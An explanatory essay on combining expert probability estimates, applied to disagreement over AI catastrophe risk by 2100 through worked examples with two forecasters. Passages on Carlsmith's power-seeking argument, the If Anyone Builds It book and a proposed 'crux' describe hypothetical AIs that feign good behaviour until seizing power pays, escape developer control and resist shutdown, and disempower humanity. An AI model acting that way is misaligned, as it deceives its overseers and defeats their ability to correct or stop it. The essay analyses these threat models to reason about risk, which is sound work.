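All three rules keep the pooled figure between the lowest and highest opinions. This can be a mistake, as another of Neyman's examples shows. A coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Two people each see one flip land heads, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will be heads. If they saw the same flip, 2/3 is the right answer for the pair. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the right answer is 3/4. The rules give 2/3 in both cases.

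**Extremizing** means moving the pooled figure away from even odds because each person holds only part of the evidence. The usual method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. Neyman mentions that a power of 2 worked well on one set of real forecasts. Squaring the odds would turn a pooled 70% into 84%.

Strictly, the pooled figure should move away from the forecasters' shared prior, which may be far from even odds. If Ann, Ben and the panel started from even odds, squaring their pooled odds of 1 to 10 gives 1 to 100, or 1%. But if all three started from a prior of 1%, a pooled figure of 9% means that the evidence has raised the odds about tenfold, and squaring that factor takes the estimate to about 50%. The same three opinions could justify 1% or 50%, depending on the prior, and nobody agrees on what the prior is.

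Extremizing also requires people to have different evidence. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of close collaborators needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs very little or no extremizing, because the members already use nearly all the information the team has.

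Most people with a considered view on AI catastrophe have read many of the same arguments, and participants in the 2022 tournament spent months discussing them in teams. Suppose ten people read one persuasive essay and each raises their estimate from 10% to 30%. Extremizing their average would count the essay more than once. For long-term AI risk, it seems safer not to extremize the pooled figure.

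### How many separate opinions there are

People who share sources also share mistakes. If a hundred tourists estimate the height of a tower after reading the same inaccurate guidebook, averaging their answers won't remove the guidebook's error. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent opinions in a group of n people who are equally accurate individually:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

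Here r is the average correlation between two people's errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. The formula gives the number of independent people whose average would be as accurate as the group's.

With r = 0.3, 100 people count as 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Adding more people of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 3.3.

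The correlation that matters when combining opinions is between people's errors, not between the opinions themselves. A hundred competent people who do the same sum will nearly all agree, and that isn't suspicious. Agreement is weaker evidence when people would have agreed even if they were wrong. People can share errors without copying one another, for example because they had the same training or looked at the same misleading cases.

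Correlated errors weaken appeals to a majority. Suppose 1,000 researchers put the risk at 10%, and Ann belongs to a community of 50 people who put it at 90%. The researchers outnumber the community 20 to 1. But if the correlation between any two researchers' errors is 0.3, the average of their estimates is only about as reliable as the average from 3.3 people with independent errors.

But Ann has to apply the formula to her own side too. Her community is smaller and more tightly knit, and many of its members learned about the subject from the same few writers, so suppose its correlation is 0.6. Its 50 members then count as 1.6 people. The majority still outweighs them, but by about 2 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. The same applies to Ben if he belongs to a similar community of 50 sceptics whose estimate is 0.1%.

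| | Geometric pool by headcount | Geometric pool by effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and Ann's community | 12% | 32% |
| Researchers and Ben's community | 8% | 2.3% |

The correction helps both contrarians, but neither gets close to their original credence. It also assumes that the two groups' errors are unrelated and that individual members of both groups are equally accurate. The correlations here are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones for forecasts about 2100 without knowing the outcome. The formula is still a good reason to distrust anyone who cites the number of people on one side while arguing that the other side is an echo chamber.

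### Treating opinions as evidence

Ann could treat each opinion as evidence, like the missing coat in Maria's hallway, and multiply her odds by that opinion's likelihood ratio instead of averaging the opinions.

On this approach, two people who agree may justify more confidence than either of them has. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) discusses Christensen's example of a doctor who is 97% confident of a drug dose. A colleague works it out independently and is 96% confident of the same dose. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, which is absurd, since two doctors are very unlikely to both go wrong and arrive at the same dose.

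Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the two people's odds, a rule they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". The doctors' odds are about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, so their combined odds are more than 750 to 1. The rule exactly matches Bayes' theorem if the listener thinks the other person's odds are a fair measure of independent evidence.

Upco also gives the same answer whatever order the opinions arrive in. Someone at 30% who averages with a person at 50% and then with a person at 80% ends at 60%. In the opposite order, they would end at 52.5%. With Upco, they end at about 63% either way. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, consider people who also adjust their other beliefs after each opinion they hear. They prove that, given a few plausible conditions, only Upco guarantees that the order won't matter.

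One of those conditions is that two people at 50% should stay at 50%, which means that an opinion of 50% counts as no evidence either way. That is natural for an election between two evenly matched candidates but not for an AI catastrophe. Easwaran and colleagues allow for other starting points. If three friends in Southern California know that 80% of days are sunny, a friend who reports an 80% chance of sun on Saturday adds no evidence. A friend who reports 90% adds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9/4, because the odds rise from 4:1 to 9:1.

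The other weak point is the assumption of independence. Ten people who each say 60% based on entirely separate evidence would justify a combined figure of 98%. To allow for overlapping evidence, Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising each person's odds to a power below 1. For example, if five people are worth only three independent ones, the power is 3/5. With an error correlation of 0.3, ten people count as 2.7 independent ones, so the power is 0.27 and the combined figure falls to about 75%.

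Agreement adds even less when everyone has the same evidence and differs only in how they interpret it. Suppose two meteorologists study identical data, which support a chance of rain of either 60% or 40%. Each is 75% sure that the right figure is 60%, so each reports 55%. Once they learn that they agree, they can be 90% sure that 60% is right, which raises their estimate to 58%. The estimate could never exceed 60%, however many colleagues agreed, because that is the most the data support. Ann's friends have read what she has read, so their agreement can reassure her that she understood the arguments, but it can't make the arguments stronger.

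An opinion's likelihood ratio also depends on how likely the person was to give that opinion whether or not the danger is real. Suppose a member of Ann's reading group says 90%. She thinks there was an 80% chance of hearing this if the danger is real and a 70% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. If a long-standing sceptic says the same thing, Ann might put those chances at 5% and 1%, which gives a ratio of 5. Ben should likewise learn more from a worried researcher who becomes calm than from another sceptic who stays calm.

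Dietrich and List suggest using geometric averaging to combine opinions that rest on shared information, and multiplying those that rest on private information. People who disagree about AI rely mostly on shared information, so geometric averaging is the better default.

### Double counting and herding

Every method in this section goes wrong if people report opinions that already include one another's. Easwaran and colleagues describe a person at 80% who consults two others, both at 60%, all with independent evidence. Multiplying the three odds gives 90%. But if the two others first combine their evidence and each report 69%, multiplying gives 95%, as if the first person had consulted four people at 60% instead of two.

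In Lewis's terms, the two others reported their all-things-considered credences when the listener needed their independent impressions. The listener can't tell from a probability alone which of these it is, and a survey that asks only for a probability will probably collect a mixture of both.

When people report in sequence, later reports can move towards earlier ones, which is called **herding**. Suppose four researchers publish estimates one after another. The first has an impression of 40%, and the other three each have an impression of 10%. Each of those three publishes a figure halfway between their own impression and the average of the estimates already published.

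| Researcher | Independent impression | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 10% | 25% |
| Third | 10% | 21% |
| Fourth | 10% | 19% |
| Average | 17.5% | 26% |

The first researcher's impression has 55% of the weight in the published average instead of 25%, only because it came first. A reader would also conclude that nobody puts the risk below 19%, although three of the four researchers think it looks like 10%. All four have been honest and have shown the modesty that philosophers recommend. If the first researcher had been an optimist, the group would have herded towards a low number instead.

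### Saying one number and believing another

A dissenter who reports an independent impression can improve a group's accuracy even if the dissenter is less accurate than everyone else. Suppose one dissenter joins the 100 people with an error correlation of 0.3. The dissenter's errors are unrelated to theirs, but the dissenter's squared error is on average twice as large as each of theirs. If the group gives the dissenter the best possible weight, about 13%, the group's expected squared error falls by 13%. Adding another 100 people like the original ones would reduce it by only about 1%.

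That is a strong argument for sharing a dissenting estimate, but not for believing it. In this example, the dissenter's own estimate has an expected squared error more than seven times that of the improved group estimate. This supports Lewis's advice to tell others one's independent impression but bet on the consensus.

Ann could say, "The arguments look 90% convincing to me, but taking other people into account, I believe 20%." The 20% is only an illustration, but a listener would know to pool the 90% and that she would bet based on the 20%. Ben could likewise give his 0.1% along with a higher figure that takes other people into account. Giving both numbers also makes it harder to use the value of dissent as an excuse for an extreme belief.

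The benefit of including a dissenter depends on her errors being different from the group's. If Ann's 90% mostly repeats what a few well-known pessimists have already said, the group gains little from it. Exaggerating doesn't help either. If the arguments lead her to 50% but she says 90% to balance the optimists, she adds an error of her own, and listeners who take her at her word will give it weight.

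## Calculating how much evidence the contrarian view needs

Pooling leaves Ann and Ben close to the panel's 10% unless they give their own opinions a lot of weight. They need evidence to return to their original figures. Muehlhauser's method in *Model Combination and Adjustment* allows a final correction based on one's own reasoning, and the multiplication rule gives the size of the correction they would need.

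The panel's odds of a catastrophe are 1 to 9 and Ann's are 9 to 1, so she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 in favour of a catastrophe. Ben's odds are 1 to 999, so he needs a ratio of 111 against it. Because no evidence can be more than 100% likely, Ann can have had at most a 1.2% chance of finding her evidence if AI is going to turn out fine, and Ben at most a 0.9% chance of finding his if the catastrophe is coming.

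These figures depend on the starting estimate:

| Starting estimate | Ratio Ann needs in favour | Ratio Ben needs against |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 441 | 20 |
| 10% | 81 | 111 |
| 30% | 21 | 428 |

Someone could reasonably start at 2%. The superforecasters of 2022 gave about that figure for the same event without the condition of rapid progress, and Ben got 2.4% from the reference classes after giving less weight to the comparison with species. But the two ratios in each row multiply to about 9,000, the ratio of Ann's odds to Ben's, so a lower start reduces the ratio Ben needs by the same factor that it raises Ann's. At 2%, Ben still needs a ratio of 20.

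### Is 81 a lot?

Everyday evidence is often much stronger than this. In *Strong Evidence is Common* (2021), the alignment researcher Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. The listener would then probably bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says "Mark Xu". At most one person in a million has that name, so hearing it had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. Ben therefore can't dismiss Ann's view just because 81 sounds large.

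The saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous, is correct as a rule about odds. The less likely a claim is at the start, the higher the ratio it needs. Ben might want to use the saying against Ann, but from a starting estimate of 10%, his own claim needs slightly more evidence than hers. Her claim needs more only if the starting estimate is below about 9%, so Ben would first have to argue for a lower estimate.

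When Xu states a name, that is strong evidence of Xu's real name because people seldom lie about their names, as anyone can confirm from experience. Nobody has similar experience of how often arguments about AI in 2100 turn out to be right. Nearly everyone who hears Xu's name also believes it. If the panel had evidence that strong for a catastrophe, its median estimate would be higher than 10%.

### What the panel already knows

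Suppose a bookmaker's odds imply that a horse has a 10% chance of winning. A racegoer knows that the horse won its last three races, but the bookmaker knows this too and has already taken it into account in the odds. The wins are good evidence about the horse, but they give the racegoer no reason to disagree with the odds. Seeing the horse limp that morning, before anyone else did, would give the racegoer a reason to disagree.

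The panel's 10% also reflects what its members already know. In the earlier example, the arguments about AI multiplied Ann's odds by 9 and divided Ben's by 10. Suppose the panel's members have read the same arguments and multiplied their own odds by 3 in response. If Ann's reading is right and theirs is wrong, she can replace their 3 with her 9, raising the estimate from 10% to 25%. If Ben's reading is right, he can replace the 3 with his one tenth, lowering the estimate to 0.4%. Neither reaches their original number. If each thinks the panel is as likely as they are to be right about the arguments, Ann ends at about 17% and Ben at about 5%.

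So a piece of evidence counts only if the others lack it or have misjudged it. New data, like Szilard's neutron measurements, is the best candidate. An employee of an AI company who has seen unpublished test results might have something comparable, but Ann and Ben don't. Even a worrying discovery about today's AI is only loosely connected to what happens by 2100. If each discovery had a likelihood ratio of 4, three independent ones would raise Ann's probability from 10% to 88%, still short of her 90%.

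Ann might instead have an argument that the others haven't heard, which is plausible for the many AI researchers who have barely thought about the subject. She can estimate how they would react to it from the views of people who already know it. Hubinger, who knows the case for extinction well, puts the risk at over 10% within a decade, and Irving puts it at about 50% with no date. Going from 10% to 50% takes a ratio of 9. The comparison is rough, since Hubinger and Irving are judging a worse outcome over different periods. People who find such arguments convincing are also more likely to specialize in them, which makes 9 more likely to be too high than too low.

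An argument is much weaker evidence for a contrarian view if the people who disagree have already considered and rejected it. Lewis describes a student in an introductory economics class who learns a seemingly decisive objection to the minimum wage: employers will dismiss workers whose labour is worth less to them than the legal minimum. Yet a poll of 38 American economists found them fairly evenly divided on whether a higher minimum would make it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. The economists obviously know the objection, and they probably also know something the student doesn't. The student can't count the objection as new evidence without finding out what that is.

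A bias in the others can also justify a correction, but only if the bias has a known direction and a plausible size. If working for AI companies leads people to halve the odds they report, correcting for it raises a 10% estimate to 18%. For bias alone to justify 90%, the panel would have to be understating the odds by a factor of 81. Removing the biased people may not produce an extreme answer either. Among philosophers, belief in God strongly predicts the view that free will is incompatible with determinism. Lewis points out that even if we ignored all the religious philosophers, the rest would be far from unanimous.

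### Sharing the evidence

People tend to overrate evidence they think only they have. Experts may already know about it and consider it too weak to discuss, or it may be in a paper the contrarian hasn't read. Lewis therefore recommends making the evidence public. If informed people change their minds, it was as strong as it seemed, but if they move only a little, the contrarian should give it less weight. Until the evidence is shared, the contrarian's credence should be a cautious forecast of what informed people would believe after seeing it.

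If Ann's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 81, people who start at 10% should end near 90%. If they end at 18% instead, they have treated it as having a ratio of 2.

The contrarian might reply that people resist good evidence for bad reasons, and they sometimes do. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, made the staff of a maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The share of mothers who died fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many doctors still rejected his conclusion, partly because it didn't fit the medical theories of the time and partly because it implied they had been killing their patients.

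Resistance makes Lewis's test less informative but not worthless. Suppose Ann is 80% sure that her argument is sound. She expects a sound argument to persuade informed readers half the time and an unsound one to persuade them 5% of the time. If they remain unconvinced, her confidence should fall to 68%. If she had instead expected a sound argument to persuade them 90% of the time, her confidence should have fallen to 30%. She needs to choose these figures before she shows anyone the argument, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that unconvinced readers were always going to be stubborn.

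She can also choose readers who have little to lose by agreeing with her, such as retired researchers or forecasters paid for accuracy, and ask them to restate the argument before they judge it. Someone who restates it well and still rejects it probably hasn't misunderstood it. Ben should do the same with people who worry about AI but don't earn their living from it. Unlike Ann and Ben, Semmelweis had a count of deaths before and after he introduced handwashing.

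### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), this is only the chance of disaster if the report's reasoning is sound. A reader has to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

credence = (chance the argument is sound × credence if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × credence if it is flawed)

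If the chance that the report contains a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it does is also one in a thousand, then the overall chance of disaster is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

Ord and colleagues wrote about the risk that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One study of a New York collider took about 30 steps to conclude that one kind of disaster had a chance of less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was 0.3%, which is over a million times the estimated risk. The wider safety case did have a flaw. It counted the Earth's survival of similar natural collisions as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived.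 Two researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but nobody could have known that in advance.

The formula also applies to very high estimates. Suppose Ann has an argument that the catastrophe is 99% likely, and Ben has one that it is impossible. If either argument is flawed, its owner falls back on the panel's 10%.

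| Chance the argument is sound | Ann's credence | Ben's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 5% |
| 70% | 72% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.1% |

Ann's argument must be about 90% likely to be sound to support her credence of 90%, while Ben's must be 99% likely to be sound to support his credence of 0.1%. If Ann's confidence that her argument is sound fell to 68% after her readers rejected it, her credence should fall to about 70%.

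In the calculation with likelihood ratios, Ben needed only slightly more evidence than Ann, but in the table he can have only a tenth as much doubt about the argument. These results are consistent. The ratios of 81 and 111 are the total effect that the evidence must have after every allowance for error, while the table shows how reliable a single, very powerful argument must be to have that effect.

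Ben's target is harder because he has so little room for error. Ann's argument supports 99% and she claims only 90%, so she can lose nine percentage points. Each percentage point of doubt about the argument takes away about 0.9 points, so her claim can withstand about ten points of doubt. Ben can lose only a tenth of a point, and each point of doubt takes away a tenth of a point, so his claim can withstand only one. Ann has this advantage only because her argument is so strong. If it supported just 90% when sound, her claim couldn't withstand any doubt.

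If Ann and Ben fell back on 2% instead of 10%, Ann would need to be 91% sure of her argument, which is only a small change for her, and Ben would need to be 95% sure of his.

Few arguments are that reliable. Ord and colleagues estimate from several studies that hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although the arithmetic is simple and a mistake can kill. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying, though many such errors don't change a paper's conclusion. Ben's argument about the rest of the century is untested, yet he needs it to be at least as reliable as a hospital's dosing.

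Several independent arguments can together provide enough evidence even when no single one does. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had three reasons to think that its collider wouldn't make a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Such black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth. If they somehow lost the charge, dense stars would have captured the ones made by cosmic rays, and any kind that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago.

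Ben could try something similar. He might argue that AIs won't want to harm people, that developers could stop them if they did, and that no AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If each argument is enough on its own and has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. With a fallback of 10%, that leaves a risk of 0.08%, which is below his 0.1%. But this calculation assumes that the arguments fail independently. If there is even a 2% chance that all three rest on the same false assumption, such as that future AI will behave much like today's, the risk is at least 0.2%. Ann could likewise combine two independent arguments for 99%, each 70% likely to be sound, and reach 91%, but she would also have to consider whether they share an assumption that could be false.

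### Arguments with many steps

The case for an AI catastrophe usually requires several claims to be true together. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides it into six claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Nate Soares of MIRI gave his own probabilities in a review, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Superforecasters later gave theirs, which Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

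| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
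| This ends with nearly all humans permanently losing power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

Carlsmith stressed that his estimate was unstable. It ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and high guesses for each step, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The reviewers' estimates in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* vary even more. The philosopher David Thorstad estimated 0.00002%, mainly because he gave 0.1% to the claim that safe versions are much harder to build and 0.5% to the claim that humans permanently lose power. His estimate should also allow for the chance that he is wrong. If there is a 1% chance that he badly misjudged those two steps and the risk is really 5%, his estimate should be over 2,000 times higher.

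Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can produce an estimate that is much too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* cites the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March Trump had passed four. At 50% for each of the remaining two, his chance would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

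Trump's chance of passing every stage depended on how good a campaigner he was. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong. A strong candidate passes each stage 90% of the time, and a weak one 45% of the time. His chance of passing the first stage is then about 50%. Someone who used that figure for all six stages would give him a 1.5% chance of winning, but the right answer is 6%. Once he has passed four stages, he is probably strong, and his chance of passing the last two is 59%. It is hard to imagine the earlier successes vividly enough to raise the later probabilities this much.

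People also avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the product. Soares calculates that answers around 50% give 12.5% for three steps and under 2% for six. His own answers gave 77% for a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument and 69% for the six-step version, and he thought both were too low. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, was surprised that his answers multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of per cent. The superforecasters' direct estimate was 1%, five times the product of their medians, although the product of medians can differ from a direct estimate even if nobody is biased.

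A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound for this reason, but he would add only a percentage point or two.

Soares objects most to the choice of which outcome requires every step to go its way. He imagines someone who thinks humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that we might survive even if some of these conditions aren't met. If we had a 30% chance of surviving whenever at least one was missing, the overall chance would rise to 46%. He adds that some claims do need every part to be true, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating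 them. The number of steps should reflect how many separate things must happen, which no rule about format can determine.

Stories with many steps can also seem too likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, but the average estimate for it was over three times as high. The invasion gave people a reason to expect the break, which made the story more convincing.

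*The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's criticism of Silver may help explain why people fail to multiply. In ordinary life, passing one stage often makes the next more likely, so multiplying as if the stages were independent would be a mistake. But when the stages really are independent, failing to multiply leads to overconfidence. Ten independent stages that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all happening, though someone who agrees with each one may feel about 90% sure that they all will. Carlsmith had a doubt of this kind about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go".

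Ann and Ben have already assumed that AI becomes extremely capable, so five of Carlsmith's steps remain. Ben could reach about 0.1% by giving each step 25%, while Ann would need to give each step 98% to reach 90%. Ben's numbers sound like ordinary scepticism and Ann's sound fanatical, but these impressions aren't evidence about AI. Each of them should estimate the final probability directly as well as step by step, then do the same for survival, and explain any large difference between the results.

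Carlsmith also shared his evidence with informed people. Superforecasters read his report in detail and gave a final estimate of 1%, against his original 5%. He moved only a little towards them, because their written arguments didn't persuade him, their record on long-term questions was unproven, and he had already expected many thoughtful people to be less worried. He admitted that if higher estimates would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him less so. How far he should have moved depends on how surprising their answer was, and he hadn't written down a forecast of it beforehand.

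### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The best-known recent argument for a view like Ann's is Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Developers train AIs without designing or fully understanding what results, so an AI can end up with goals that only loosely match what its training rewarded. Evolution, for example, "trained" humans to seek energy-rich food, and they invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence with strange goals would use the Earth's resources in ways that left no room for people. It would win any conflict, and its makers would not survive to learn from the failure.

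The book relies on public facts, so it gives Ann no private data. Much of its argument was also familiar to informed opponents. In 2021 Soares told Carlsmith that humanity would waste any warning from a smaller AI disaster, as he expected it to waste the warning from the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but thought an AI that killed 50 million people would provoke bans and intense international cooperation. He also didn't think evolution was strong evidence about how hard it is to give AIs the right goals when someone is intelligently trying to.

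Critics of the book made related objections. The philosopher William MacAskill argued that developers can do things that evolution couldn't, such as examining an AI's behaviour in many situations and changing its training. He also thought the book moved too quickly from the claim that an AI's goals will be imperfect to the claim that they will be catastrophic. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the argument depends on a sudden jump in AI's abilities and that the book gives little support for this assumption. If abilities grow gradually, people may be able to learn from failures that don't kill them.

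Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that however gradual the progress, there must be a first time that an AI is able to defeat humanity, and that tests on weaker systems may not show what that AI will do. This is a serious point, and it might be new to an AI researcher who has hardly considered the subject. But it shows only that success isn't guaranteed, not that failure is 99% likely. If Ann's argument depends on four independent claims, she must be about 97% sure of each to be 90% sure of them all.

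The panel gave its 10% about eight months after the book came out, so some members had surely read or heard its arguments, though others may not have. Suppose Ann generously assumes that the book would multiply the panel's odds by 5 if everyone read it carefully. Her credence would then be 36%. To reach 90%, she would need evidence from another source that multiplies the odds by about 16.

### The case for very low risk

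Ben's side has no equally famous book, but Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is probably the most influential recent argument that people can keep control of advanced AI. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies, laws and habits change slowly. They also expect organisations to give an AI important tasks only after it has proved reliable on lesser ones, and to limit it with audits, restricted access and other ordinary safeguards.

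Much of this is good evidence against a sudden catastrophe in general. But Ann and Ben's claim assumes that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Slow adoption could still follow fast invention, but to argue this, Ben has to apply the history of electricity to a technology that could do the work of its own adoption.

Informed opponents have also considered the argument about proving reliability. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that an AI with the wrong goals might behave well long after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk. If a dangerous AI would pass the early tests as often as a safe one, passing them has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. Ben would need evidence that developers can catch an AI that is pretending, which would also persuade many of the people who now disagree with him.

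Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate this risk reliably and give no probability, so Ben can't cite them for 0.1%. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argue that developers can inspect and adjust every part of an AI's network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Their outcome isn't the same as Ben's, but his figure is only a tenth of theirs. If he assumed, as generously as Ann did, that the optimists' arguments would divide the panel's odds by 5, he would be at about 2% and would need a further ratio of 22 to reach 0.1%.

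## Choosing observations that would change the view

Ann and Ben don't have enough evidence today to justify their figures, but each can say what evidence would change their own figure. A **crux** is a question whose answer would change a person's credence in the disputed claim. The most useful cruxes for Ann and Ben will be answered within a few years, long before the outcome by 2100 is known.

### Averaging over later credences

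After Maria saw the light under the door, she was 27% sure that her flatmate was out. Suppose she knocks, and he always answers when he is in. She has a 27% chance of hearing nothing and becoming certain that he is out, and a 73% chance of hearing him and dropping to zero. The average of her two possible later credences, weighted by their chances, is 27%, which is what she believed before knocking. The same rule holds for any observation:

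current credence = (chance of the result × credence after it) + (chance of no such result × credence without it)

If the right-hand side came to 40%, Maria would expect to find, on average, that her credence was too low, so she would have a reason to raise it before knocking.

Suppose Ann chooses a test of whether developers can find harmful goals in an AI. Outside testers secretly train such goals into ten advanced systems, and the developers have until the end of 2028 to find them in at least nine. Ben chooses an AI escape as his observation. By the same date, an AI would have to get out of its developers' control and keep itself running for a month while people tried to shut it down. The chances in the first two rows are invented.

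| | Ann: developers find the goals | Ben: an AI escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if the catastrophe is coming | 10% | 40% |
| Chance if it isn't | 50% | 2% |
| Overall chance | 14% | 2% |
| Credence if it happens | 64% | 2% |
| Credence if it doesn't | 94% | 0.06% |

Ann's 14% chance that the developers succeed is 90% of 10% plus 10% of 50%. Their success is five times as probable if no catastrophe is coming, so it would cut her odds of catastrophe from 9:1 to 9:5. An escape is 20 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming, so it would raise Ben's credence from 0.1% to about 2%. In both columns, the average of the last two rows, weighted by their chances, equals the person's current credence.

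Ann can predict with 86% confidence that the test will make her slightly more pessimistic. This doesn't break the rule, because the likely rise in her pessimism is small and the unlikely fall is large.

### Expecting to be more worried later

In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith describes noticing that he and other people became more worried about catastrophe when a company released a better AI, even though they had expected AI to improve. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be "scary smart". This person would put the risk of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall estimate should already be 42%. But they say 10%, because the danger feels unreal from far away.

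Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. His original estimate of a 5% risk by 2070 included a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI, so it implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once such AI existed. When he imagined that situation, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and he concluded that 5% was too low.

Carlsmith advises adopting now the worry you expect to feel later, but only if that later feeling deserves trust. Someone with a phobia of flying may know that they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on the plane, and they shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. On AI, Carlsmith tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more. He adds that if his future self turns out to be less afraid, he should take that equally seriously.

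The averaging rule also limits how far people can expect to move. Nobody should give more than a 50% chance to their credence ever doubling, or more than a 10% chance to it ever rising tenfold. If Ben thought he had a 20% chance of reaching 1%, that possibility alone would add 0.2% to his average, which is twice his credence. He should give himself at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, and at most a 1% chance of ever reaching the panel's 10%. The same limit means that Ann, a pessimist, should give herself at most a 20% chance of ever falling to 50%, and that someone at 99.99%, like Yampolskiy, must be at least 99% sure of never falling as low as 99%.

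Some people can reasonably expect to become more worried. In an example Carlsmith borrows from Katja Grace, passengers on a river boat are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so they put their chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. They will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. Similarly, a person who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe can expect to worry more as its arrival becomes certain. The increase is small, though, and seeing no sign would not justify a jump to 50%.

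Ben can't use the waterfall to explain even a small increase, because his claim already assumes that AI advances rapidly by 2030. If he suspects that the AI of 2030 would frighten him into saying 2%, his estimate should be close to 2% today.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The most thorough search for cruxes about AI is the adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues ran in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about an existential catastrophe from AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

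| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The arguments contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. If the sceptics had found the case for danger as strong as Ann needs it to be, with a likelihood ratio of 81, their estimate would have risen from 0.10% to about 7.5%. The case on Ben's side was no more persuasive, since he needs a ratio of 111 and the concerned group's odds fell by only a quarter.

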